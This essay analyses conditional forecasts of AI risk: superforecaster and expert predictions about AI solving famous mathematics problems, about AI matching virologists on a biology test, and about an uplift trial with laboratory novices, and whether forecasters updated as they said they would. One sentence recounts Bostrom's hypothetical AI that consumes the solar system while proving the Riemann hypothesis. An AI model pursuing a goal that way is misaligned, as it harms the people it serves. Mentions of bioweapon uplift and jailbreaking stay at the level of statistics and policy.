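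The experts' advantage also didn't extend to other technologies. Both groups overestimated progress in clean energy, and the experts in that field were further off. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts may simply expect more progress in their own fields than superforecasters do, which would make them more accurate only when progress is fast.

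### A famous open problem by 2030

A year after the tournament, FRI asked about unsolved math problems, unlike the Olympiad's, which people have already solved. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics forecast events that might change their views of the risk. One question was whether, by 2030, an AI system would be responsible for solving at least one of "the Collatz Conjecture, the unsolved Hilbert's problems, or the unsolved Millennium ...". Researchers at Open Philanthropy, the study's funder, would judge whether an AI system was responsible, which meant that "the key pieces of a solution were identified using prompts to an AI system".

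The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. David Hilbert published a list of 23 problems at the start of the twentieth century, and some remained open in 2023. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. Six were still open when FRI asked.

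The participants also forecast the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, with and without such a solution. These are the medians:

| Group | Chance of a solution by 2030 | Risk with a solution | Risk without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 10% | 20% | 23.75% |
| Skeptics | 20% | 0.12% | 0.10% |

The skeptics thought the milestone was twice as likely as the concerned participants did. The concerned participants would become slightly less worried if it happened. If each row came from one person, the milestone would lower the concerned person's baseline of about 23.4% by 3.4 points and raise the skeptic's baseline of about 0.104% by less than 0.02 points.

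The drop may have happened because an AI capable of original mathematics could help solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The concerned group's most informative questions tended to be about alignment. But the drop may not mean much, because the medians can come from different people, each group had only 11 members, and participants were advised to spend about ten minutes on each forecast of this type. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that progress in many AI capabilities didn't seem to be a strong crux for either group. A crux is a question whose answer would noticeably change someone's forecast of a larger question, here the risk of catastrophe.

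### What happened in 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI published a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, many mathematicians considered this the most significant problem AI had yet helped to solve. Human researchers used the proof technique to disprove another major conjecture a week later. The result doesn't satisfy FRI's question because the conjecture isn't on any of the lists.

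The pace then picked up. According to OpenAI, the computation needed to find all ten solutions described in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* cost roughly $2,000. In September, an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve the Navier-Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations that describe flowing fluids. On October 6, the company released solutions to 372 of the about 4,000 open problems it had given its AI agents, and published code guaranteeing the logic for 127 of them. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that each solution took as much computing power as about three hours of reasoning by OpenAI's public models. thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) notes that, by one ranking, the release covered 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics.

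On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that describes how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had worked on it with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Two groups of Lean specialists confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026).

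FRI's condition has therefore been met, more than three years before the deadline. Navier-Stokes alone satisfies it, because it was an unsolved Millennium problem in 2023 and an AI model found the solution. The panel at Open Philanthropy makes the official decision, but it is hard to see how it could apply the wording and answer no.

The Riemann hypothesis takes slightly more argument, because a mathematician was closely involved. Alpöge describes directing the project toward a promising approach, after which Claude made advances that went beyond Alpöge's command of some of the mathematics (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Claude suggested, for example, how long to make a chain of theta lifts, a technical construction in the argument, according to International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). FRI meant this sort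 of contribution by key pieces of a solution. A rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI doesn't change the answer, because FRI asked about "a solution", not the only one. The hypothesis qualifies as a Millennium problem, although it might not have qualified through Hilbert's list, where it is only one part of the eighth problem.

The Metaculus question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) covers nearly the same milestone in stricter terms. It requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035. Alpöge's involvement could disqualify the Riemann proof, and even the Navier-Stokes proof wouldn't count until a journal published it. The Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to award its prize for the Riemann hypothesis, and its president says the rules date from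 before the AI era. Someone whose conditional forecast used the Metaculus wording could honestly say that the condition hadn't been met yet, even though it had been met under FRI's wording.

Forecasts with looser wording also put the date too late. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025), the median forecast from 339 experts was a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. Traders in a small prediction market, *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, were closer. While six problems were still open, they put a 55% chance on the years from 2025 to 2029.

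Forecasters remained cautious even when the news should have been fresh in their minds. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that any additional Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. This forecast would look fine on its own, since things with a 10% chance do happen, but it looks worse next to the 2.3% for the Olympiad and the low probabilities for the three language tests, all of which missed in the same direction.

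### Who changed their minds, and had they said they would?

In a post soon after the announcement of the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He compared the announcement to a private company producing a million tons of partly enriched uranium.

If people had named this warning sign in advance, it would be something like a stated update. The best-known earlier use of the hypothesis is in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where an AI told to prove it turns the solar system into computing hardware. The story is about what an AI might do in pursuit of a harmless-sounding goal, and it is a vivid reason to associate the hypothesis with danger. But Bostrom doesn't estimate the risk before and after a proof. If Yudkowsky had this warning in mind,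 nobody can use it to work out how much a consistent person should have changed their estimate in November 2026.

FRI's concerned participants did give such numbers, but in the opposite direction. A member who followed the group's medians would have become slightly less worried after Navier-Stokes and would not have updated again after the Riemann proof, because the condition had already been met. Yudkowsky need not share these forecasts, but the contrast shows that we can't safely assume worried people will treat an impressive result as bad news. A new survey of the 22 participants would show whether the concerned group did become less worried.

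Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes a change of mind about AI forecasting. Its writer, who works with an AI forecasting company, had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't match the best human forecasters on social and political questions, partly because the models didn't seem good at producing new insights near the frontier of knowledge. The writer dropped that objection because AI can now solve important open problems in mathematics, and now thinks AI forecasters are close to human level.

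As quoted in the newsletter, the writer didn't commit earlier to updating on mathematics, although this looks like a response to a crux. More direct evidence also appeared over the same year. FRI announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on its own test, and AI agents held five of the top ten places in a current Metaculus tournament. The writer would have had good reason to reconsider even if the Riemann hypothesis were still open.

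Mathematicians mostly revised their views about mathematics. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford had never expected to see a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that OpenAI's model proved in October, and he called the proof of the full hypothesis several orders of magnitude more shocking. Terence Tao of UCLA had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Both men understand the problem better than almost anyone, yet they were far off about when a milestone would arrive, and their expectations did not include a forecast of what it would mean for anything else.

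The mathematician Timothy Gowers made a broader forecast in 2000, predicting a golden age in which computers would handle routine checks while mathematicians worked on deeper ideas. Gowers thought it would probably be short, because within the next century computers would become good enough at proving theorems to transform research completely. An OpenAI model has since solved, on its first attempt, two problems that Gowers had spent considerable time on. Gowers found the experience unpleasant, but it was consistent with the forecast. Because the forecast allowed a century, it could have been right about the direction whether AI caught up in 2026 or in 2090.

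### What an early milestone leaves untested

The mathematics results test only the forecasts of the milestone itself. The concerned group gave it a 10% chance and the skeptics gave it 20%, for Brier scores of 0.81 and 0.64, both poor. Nobody can yet check the forecasts of risk given the milestone, which were 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the skeptics. The two groups differed by a factor of two on the milestone and by a factor of more than 160 on the risk, so nearly all of the disagreement that matters is about the risk.

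Christiano's first scoring proposal would give people who forecast AI progress well more weight when they forecast its dangers. Suppose that in 2023 an observer trusted the two groups equally and averaged their implied baselines, arriving at a risk of about 12%. The skeptics gave the milestone twice the probability that the other group did, so once AI had solved Navier-Stokes, the observer would trust the skeptics twice as much. With those weights, the average of the groups' risk forecasts given the milestone is about 7%. The observer would have become much less worried about AI because it had solved a famous problem sooner than either group expected.

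Scoring the groups on the Olympiad would instead make an observer more worried about extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts were more worried than the superforecasters and gave an AI gold medal nearly four times the probability. So the answer depends on which milestone the observer scores. The difference between 10% and 20% on the mathematics question came from quick forecasts in two small groups, and it can't support conclusions about the end of the century.

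The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' short-run accuracy, measured on the 38 of 172 tournament questions that had resolved, with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts had similar accuracy scores, and the best and worst groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. Individually, neither superforecasters nor experts beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

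That finding is weaker than it may sound, because most of the resolved questions weren't about AI, and accuracy on the price of hydrogen may have little to do with judgment about AI risk. The experts would look better if the analysis covered only the AI questions, but the result would then depend almost entirely on one surprise about language models. FRI itself concludes that short-run accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-run views to trust. Rosenberg and colleagues also leave open how much to trust a side's forecasts for 2100 if it turns out to be right about 2030.

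A wrong forecast about a milestone can still bear on a risk forecast if both rest on the same assumption. In the 2023 study, the skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. Their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. A series of results that arrive years early is evidence against slow change, so a skeptic who relied on that assumption should raise their estimate of the risk. But many skeptics also doubted that a capable AI would develop goals that lead to human extinction, and some thought that killing every human would remain difficult. A proof about prime numbers doesn't bear much on either doubt. Understanding AI also raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming.

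The skeptics' 0.12% also may not be their considered response to what happened. FRI's question would have resolved to yes if a mathematician had found the key to one problem with a chatbot's help in late 2029, and it also resolves to yes if one company's model solves hundreds of open problems in a few weeks of 2026. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that people may picture different events when they answer a conditional question. Participants who think dangerous AI is unlikely might imagine the condition being met only in some innocuous way, and so say that it would barely change their forecast. A skeptic who now raises their forecast to 1% may be responding sensibly to a more dramatic event than the one they had in mind.

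The next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and AI experts 9%. The condition for Christiano's stated updates has already been met, and one of the outcomes has a date, so the 40% chance of transformative AI by 2040 can now be scored like any other forecast. Its Brier score will be 0.36 if transformative AI arrives by then and 0.16 if it doesn't.

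## Bioweapon risk if AI matches expert virologists

Mathematical milestones are only distantly related to the harms people fear from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's study of epidemic risk, the source of the 0.3% and 1.5% forecasts, used milestones much more closely related to those harms. AI had already met one of the study's milestones by the time it was published in July 2025.

The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME. The 46 experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* included faculty from top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, members of an engineering biology consortium, attendees of major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tank researchers. Twenty-seven of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% of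 all 46 had a doctorate. The institute also invited 22 superforecasters with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

The median superforecaster put the baseline yearly risk at 0.38%, slightly above the experts' 0.3%, according to Forecasting AI Futures' *AI and Biological Risk*, a blog post that draws on the full study. These baselines don't show the experts leaning toward concern, but the sample may still lean that way, because people who attend a workshop on AI and biosecurity probably take the danger more seriously than the average biologist does.

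### How the institute put the questions

Respondents estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. According to Forecasting AI Futures, an epidemic causing more than $1 trillion in damage would also count. In a later survey with the same thresholds, the Forecasting Research Institute included both deliberate releases and accidental ones, such as laboratory leaks. If it did the same here, the 0.3% forecast covers accidents as well as bioterrorism.

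The institute then asked respondents to forecast the 2028 risk again under thirteen scenarios in which an evaluation in the first quarter of 2026 had shown a particular AI capability. Some scenarios were based on test scores and others on the results of hypothetical trials measuring uplift, which is how much access to AI improves people's success at a task.

One of the test-score conditions used the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions about troubleshooting difficult laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, developed it. To meet the condition, AI had to match the best of five teams of virologists. The combined scenario in the last row of this table supposed that AI helped 10% of non-experts make influenza virus, produced plausible attack plans and helped non-experts obtain sensitive DNA:

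| Supposed AI capability | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% | 0.38% |
| Matches the best team on the virology test | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| Combined scenario | 2.3% | 3% |

The Forecasting Research Institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar to the experts'. Their baselines were similar, and both medians rose about eightfold in the combined scenario, but on the virology test the experts' median rose fivefold while the superforecasters' didn't quite double. The superforecasters seem to have given a test score much less weight than evidence that AI had helped real people succeed, though chance could explain part of the gap, since there were only 22 superforecasters. The well-known fivefold figure comes from the experts alone.

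The institute's chart shows a 95% confidence interval around each expert median. The interval indicates how much the median might shift with a different sample of experts, not how much the experts disagree. That disagreement is probably very large. In the institute's later survey, which also had a median of 0.3%, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

### What the two numbers imply about timing

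The experts' median forecasts were a 0.3% risk overall and a 1.5% risk if AI reaches the milestone. Anyone who held exactly these two forecasts could give the milestone at most a 20% chance, because 0.3% divided by 1.5% is 0.2. Even 20% would be too high for most people, since it implies no risk at all without the milestone. A 5% chance of the milestone implies a 0.24% risk without it, and a 10% chance implies a 0.17% risk. The superforecasters' medians allow a chance of up to 54%.

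The ceiling applies only to the first quarter of 2026, the date in the question. A respondent could be sure that AI would eventually match the virologists and still stay under it. The median respondent didn't expect AI to do so until after 2030, so a chance well below 20% by early 2026 would have been natural, and the forecasts are consistent.

The fivefold update also depended on that expectation. Someone who had seen unpublished test results and was 90% sure that AI would pass by early 2026 would have stated an update of only 0.1 percentage points, even if they agreed that the risk was 1.5% with the milestone and 0.24% without it.

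### The milestone arrives

According to TIME, SecureBio scientist Seth Donoughe, a co-author of the study, was running AI models on the virology test without the respondents' knowledge while they were answering. In April 2025, his team reported that the best models outperformed virologists with doctorates. According to Forecasting AI Futures, OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, while the experts averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. The model outscored 94% of the experts.

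This didn't yet meet the condition, because team members can pool what they know and the best of five teams should outscore a typical individual. The abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* says a follow-up study measured how human teams scored and found that AI had already crossed the threshold. The institute dates o3's performance to April 2025, about two months after the survey closed and at least five years before the median respondent expected it.

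Most experts expected the capabilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040, but the institute thinks AI has likely already met another of the conditions, the one about long written answers to questions on biological threats.

The question supposed an evaluation in early 2026, not 2025, but the result would almost certainly have been the same. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, a review from the winter of 2025–2026, reports that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all outperformed human experts on the test.

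### How the condition got lost

In July 2025, TIME covered the study under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". The experts had forecast what the risk would be in 2028 if AI passed a test, which most of them thought was years away. They had made no prediction about today's AI. The headline combines their forecast with SecureBio's later finding. Combining the two assumes that the experts would keep their forecast after learning of the finding.

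The article explains the condition further down, and it warns that rare events are hard to forecast and that respondents had underestimated AI. But it attributes the figures to "the average survey respondent", when they are medians. The answers probably varied widely, so a few high forecasts could make the mean several times larger than the median. In the same article, Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, drew the milder conclusion that near-term AI capabilities could meaningfully increase the risk.

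A newsletter published the same day, TIME's *In the Loop*, changed the forecast's condition. It told readers that the experts had considered AI that could reliably give advice on building a bioweapon, and later described the condition as human-level virology advice. It concluded that AI could now do what the experts had warned about. Reliable bioweapon advice is a much more alarming condition than a test score, and respondents might well have given a higher number for it. Matching a team of virologists on a test doesn't show that o3 can reliably give such advice. The study's abstract more carefully describes the capabilities behind the 1.5% figure as hypothetical.

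### What a fivefold update requires

A respondent who held the experts' median forecasts and learned only of o3's result should have put the 2028 risk at about 1.5%. If the yearly risk then stayed constant, the chance of at least one such epidemic in a decade would be about 14%, up from about 3%. The minimum expected death toll would rise from 300 to 1,500 a year.

Respondents gave their 1.5% forecast on the assumption that AI would pass the test by early 2026, years before most of them expected it to. The forecast should therefore already have allowed for the possibility that an early pass would mean the test was easier than it looked. Someone who later uses the early pass as an excuse for not updating is counting it twice, as Tetlock's political experts did with bad luck. If anything, the risk should be higher, because o3 passed about a year before the date in the question, which leaves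 more time before 2028 for AI to improve and for people to misuse it.

New information about the test is a better reason to lower the forecast. Suppose a respondent initially sees a 60% chance that an AI able to pass would also give attackers real practical help, which would put the risk at 2.3%. In the other 40% of cases, passing would reflect only skill at answering questions, and the risk would stay at 0.3%. The overall forecast is then 1.5%. If the respondent studies the test and reverses the two probabilities, the forecast falls to 1.1%. That reduction is legitimate, but 1.1% is still more than three times the baseline. Returning to 0.3% would require certainty that passing reflects only skill at answering questions.

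The study's central uncertainty is how much a high score on the virology test reveals about practical help. The experts' answers are puzzling here. They put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched expert virologists on the test, but at 1.25% if AI enabled 50% of non-experts to make living influenza virus. A high score is worrying largely because it might indicate that AI can give non-experts this kind of help, so someone who valued the test only for that reason would have little reason to assign it the higher risk.

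A person could reasonably hold both views. An AI that matches top virologists might also help trained biologists, and a trial of non-experts provides little evidence about them. Respondents may also have taken the score as evidence of rapid, broad progress in AI, including in abilities the test doesn't measure. Or the difference may be noise, since a quarter of a percentage point is small and the two medians may come from different people.

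The research group Epoch AI considers the test substantially more informative about real-world risk than other common biology benchmarks, because it targets practical know-how that is hard to learn from a textbook. Donoughe told TIME that AI could give many more people access to the expertise needed to cause a pandemic. Safety experts have long seen troubleshooting as a major obstacle for terrorists.

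The developers' assessments were less clear. According to Forecasting AI Futures, OpenAI said in April 2025, the month of o3's result, that its systems were close to being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, it reported no definitive evidence that the model could do this. Anthropic ran a trial in which people planned how to acquire a bioweapon, and those using its Claude Opus 4 model scored 2.53 times as high as those without it. Anthropic's limit for acceptable risk was five times. Epoch AI found this limit confusing, because the group without AI scored 25%, and five times that is 125%.

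*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), which appeared in the month the survey began, goes further and argues that the available evidence doesn't support the popular concerns. It says researchers should study the whole chain of steps to a biological attack, including access to materials, skills and facilities, instead of concentrating on the information AI models can provide. If success at every other step remains unlikely, better troubleshooting adds little to the overall risk. This is a reason to state a smaller update in the survey, but a respondent who already knew the argument and still answered 1.5% can't use it to justify staying at 0.3%.

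*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses a step-by-step model to estimate that more capable AI would raise the yearly risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. The experts forecast a rise of similar size, but Righetti's estimate assumes that AI measurably helps people with laboratory work and also helps them plan attacks. It therefore offers little support for expecting so large a rise from a test score alone. Righetti also co-authored *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, so the two estimates aren't fully independent.

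Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, report that all the leading AI companies have cited SecureBio's evaluations in their risk frameworks or in the documents that accompany major releases. Speakers at a US House committee hearing on AI and biology also referred to the virology test. Mueller and Donoughe nevertheless call it an open question how performance on such tests translates into real-world risk.

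New safeguards can also justify a smaller update. By July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to stop their models from answering prompts aimed at building a bioweapon. A respondent who had assumed companies would do nothing could reasonably lower their forecast on learning this, but one who had expected such efforts had already included them in the 1.5%. The institute could tell these respondents apart by asking them, before the milestone arrives, what safeguards they expect to be in place when it does.

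The institute told TIME that it planned to survey the same experts again to see whether they had raised their forecasts as they said they would, and that this would take months. It doesn't appear to have published the results. Its later survey, run well after o3's result, found a median of 0.3%, which is what one would expect if nobody had updated. But the institute recruited that survey's participants for a different study, and some may not have known about o3 or may never have thought the test mattered.

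### Supposing safeguards as well

The institute also asked respondents to suppose that AI had enabled either 10% or 50% of non-experts to make living influenza virus, and that a set of safeguards was in place. AI companies would protect their models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules), and the most advanced models would have closed weights, so that outsiders couldn't download and run them. Major economies would also require companies that make DNA and similar molecules to screen their customers and orders.

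In the 50% scenario, the median expert's forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4% with all the safeguards in place, which removes about nine-tenths of the increase from the 0.3% baseline. The results in the 10% scenario were also close to baseline. These forecasts were about influenza, so they don't show how much the same safeguards would help after a high score on the virology test. Readers could easily conclude that the safeguards would cut the risk from 1.5%, because TIME and the study's abstract both give the 0.4% after the 1.5% for that test.

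The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% may also understate what the experts thought the safeguards would do. A forecast of 1.25% given the influenza milestone already includes some chance that companies and governments respond to it:

1.25% = P(safeguards | milestone) × 0.4% + P(no safeguards | milestone) × risk without safeguards

If a respondent thought the safeguards had a 20% chance of following the milestone, the implied risk without them is about 1.5%. At a 50% chance, the risk without them is 2.1%, and the safeguards would cut it by about four-fifths instead of two-thirds. Determining which is right requires a third forecast, of how likely the safeguards were, in addition to the experts' two published medians.

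Respondents also had to imagine a strange combination, in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a virus while safeguards stopped many of them from using the AI. One respondent might picture an unrestricted model in a controlled trial, with a restricted version on sale to the public, while another might picture capable models already in general use and safeguards arriving too late to matter much. The first would have far more reason to lower their risk estimate.

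To guide policy, answers to the safeguards question must also be causal estimates of what the safeguards would do, but respondents could have treated the adoption of safeguards as evidence about other conditions. Governments might have passed the screening law after a frightening near miss, which would be a reason to raise the forecast. Or the law might be a sign of unusually competent governments that had also improved hospitals and disease surveillance, in which case part of the fall to 0.4% would not be due to screening. Respondents probably thought mostly about the direct effects of the measures, but the medians don't show whether they did.

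A forecast with two conditions is even harder to check. Suppose a respondent gives the influenza milestone a 10% chance, and the safeguards a 20% chance if AI reaches it. The chance that both conditions hold is then only 2%, and unless they do, nobody can compare the 0.4% forecast with what happened.

The second condition doesn't hold now. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that anyone can adapt open models and run them privately, beyond regulators' reach. The law did not require DNA companies to screen orders when the study came out, and Harvard's Belfer Center recommends that the United States require screening for all but the shortest orders, including private ones. An official who quoted 0.4% as the risk under current policy would be assuming protections that don't yet exist.

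## A laboratory trial with forecasts before and after the result

The Forecasting Research Institute questioned a group of people twice, before and after they learned the result of a laboratory trial. The trial measured uplift directly, by testing whether AI helps beginners succeed at practical biology. This was a different group from the experts who gave the 1.5% forecast, and nobody has published a second survey of those experts.

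### The trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the trial in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks, four hours a day for eight weeks. Three core tasks together simulated building a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials. Active Site randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. The scientists who judged the work didn't know who had used AI.

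Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The difference is not statistically significant (ratio of success rates 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), but nine successes are too few to rule out a useful effect. The planners had chosen the number of participants expecting success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few people succeeding, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

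AI looks more useful on other measures. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes with some confidence that AI did not have a large effect, and reports signs of a modest one.

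The participants may not have used the models as well as they could have. Among those with AI, 40% never uploaded an image for it to analyze, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But heavier users of AI were not significantly more successful at the one task where Hong and colleagues could check this. The researchers caution against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that advanced AI could do. The result also dates quickly, since companies released four new frontier models while the trial was running, according to a co-author writing for METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems.

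### What the forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how many participants would complete the three core tasks. These are the median forecasts:

| Group | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Biosecurity experts | between 8% and 30% | between 16% and 40% |
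| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecast for people without AI was not bad. If their true chance of success had been 12%, the chance of five or fewer successes among the 76 would have been about 9%. The forecast for people with AI was much worse. If their true chance of success had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among the 77 would have been about one in a million.

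Superforecasters came closest to both success rates, and virologists were furthest off. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, although their order stayed the same in more than three-quarters of the institute's random resamples of the answers.

The ranking of the forecasters also depends on whether one scores their predictions of how well beginners would do or of how much AI would help. The virologists greatly overestimated how well beginners would do, perhaps because the work has become easy for them. But their medians imply that AI would multiply success by 1.3, which matches the trial's pooled estimate for the core tasks, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The virologists may therefore have had the better idea of how much AI would help.

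### The risk they attached to possible results

Respondents also forecast the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. The median baseline was 0.3%. The institute then asked them to imagine that someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models, and to forecast the risk given various results:

| Supposed result of a future trial | Median risk in 2028 |
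|---|---|
| 5% succeed at the core tasks | 0.3% |
| 25% succeed with AI and 5% without | 0.7% |
| 50% succeed at the core tasks | 1.3% |

These three medians lie almost on a straight line. The risk is about 0.2%, plus 0.02 percentage points for every percentage point of success. On this reading, the 0.2% does not depend on how well beginners do in a laboratory. That makes sense, since trained scientists and governments could also cause an outbreak, by accident or on purpose. This fixed part also explains why a fivefold rise in success only slightly more than doubles the risk.

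Respondents seem to have answered these questions in both rounds, and it's unclear from the institute's account which round the medians come from. If they come from the first, they fit poorly with the 0.3% baseline. In that round, the median respondent expected 27% of people with AI to succeed in 2025, and presumably at least as many with newer models. In the table, such a result corresponds to a risk of about 0.7%, so the baseline should have been near that too.

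The medians may come from different people. Respondents may also have based their baseline on a general impression of how rare such outbreaks are, and not thought about beginners in laboratories until they reached a later question about them. If so, a disappointing trial would leave them with little to revise, since their baseline was already as low as their forecast conditional on such a result.

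If the medians come from the second round, the conflict mostly disappears. By then respondents had seen the actual result and expected only 7% of people with AI to succeed in a 2026 trial.

### How the forecasts changed

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, now knowing the result. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

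The published medians for the full sample seem to conflict. The institute gives a median first-round baseline of 0.3% both for all 77 respondents and for the 65 who returned, but according to a footnote, the full sample's figure is 0.2% in a chart of the hypothetical results. The chart's figure may be a forecast given a trial with no large uplift, or one of the numbers may be a mistake. Dropout didn't cause the fall from 0.3% to 0.2% between surveys, because both medians come from the same 65 people. But if the full sample's baseline was 0.2%, leaving out the 12 people who didn't return changes the median by as much as it changed between surveys.

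The direction of the change is more convincing than its size. If the 35 people who changed their forecasts had been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least as lopsided as 26 to 9 would happen only about 0.6% of the time. This doesn't prove that the trial caused the change, because everyone in the second round had seen the result and there was no comparison group for measuring the effect of three months of other news.

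Surprise at the result does not seem to explain all the changes in risk forecasts. The institute used 12 questions about the trial to identify the 15 respondents who had forecast it most accurately. They should have had the least to learn from the result, yet six of the 15 lowered their risk forecast, as did 20 of the other 50, or 40% of each group. The accurate group's median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%, a larger proportional drop than in the whole sample. The group is small, and even its members may have expected more from AI than the trial found. Still, if the result had driven most of the changes, the people it surprised most would probably have revised most often.

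The institute reports that respondents cut their forecasts of beginners' ability to complete a full virus-building project, which the trial had measured, by notably more than their forecasts of an outbreak. Most had said that success in the trial's tasks was strongly correlated with the ability to make influenza virus, so they considered the trial relevant. It made sense to change their outbreak forecasts less if much of the risk of an outbreak comes from people who aren't beginners.

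### Did they update as they said they would?

Respondents started with a median risk of 0.3% and gave the same figure for a 5% success rate, the closest available match to the 5.2% that the trial found. After the result, they gave 0.2%, a fall of 0.1 percentage points where their earlier answers implied no change. If anything, they moved further than they had said they would, whereas Tetlock's political experts updated less than their own answers implied.

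The comparison is too rough to support much. The hypothetical trial used newer models, and a failure by newer models would be more reassuring than a failure by 2025 models. Someone who would stay at 0.3% after newer models failed would have little reason to fall to 0.2% after the 2025 models failed. But the medians are small and rounded to one decimal place, so 0.1 points is the smallest change that shows up, and it could come from a few people near the middle.

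Testing whether people updated as they said they would requires three numbers from each person: their baseline risk forecast, the forecast they said they would make if the trial turned out roughly as it did, and the forecast they made afterward. The institute probably has these numbers, since Active Site had asked it to record beforehand how respondents' risk forecasts would depend on the trial's result, but it has published only how many people moved in each direction. A respondent who stayed at 0.3% would be counted among the 30 who kept their forecast the same, even if they had said beforehand that such a result would lower it to 0.1%.

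The nine respondents who raised their forecasts are harder to explain, since few people are likely to have said in advance that they would worry more if AI turned out less helpful than they expected. The nine may have seen new AI models in the meantime, or moved toward the higher forecasts of other respondents.

### Why the answers came closer together

In the first survey, the middle half of the baseline forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%. The institute reports that the ranges were substantially narrower in the second round, which it attributes both to the trial's result and to respondents seeing each other's forecasts. The group learned something if the trial resolved a disagreement about the facts, but it may be no better informed if people moved toward the median because it was the median.

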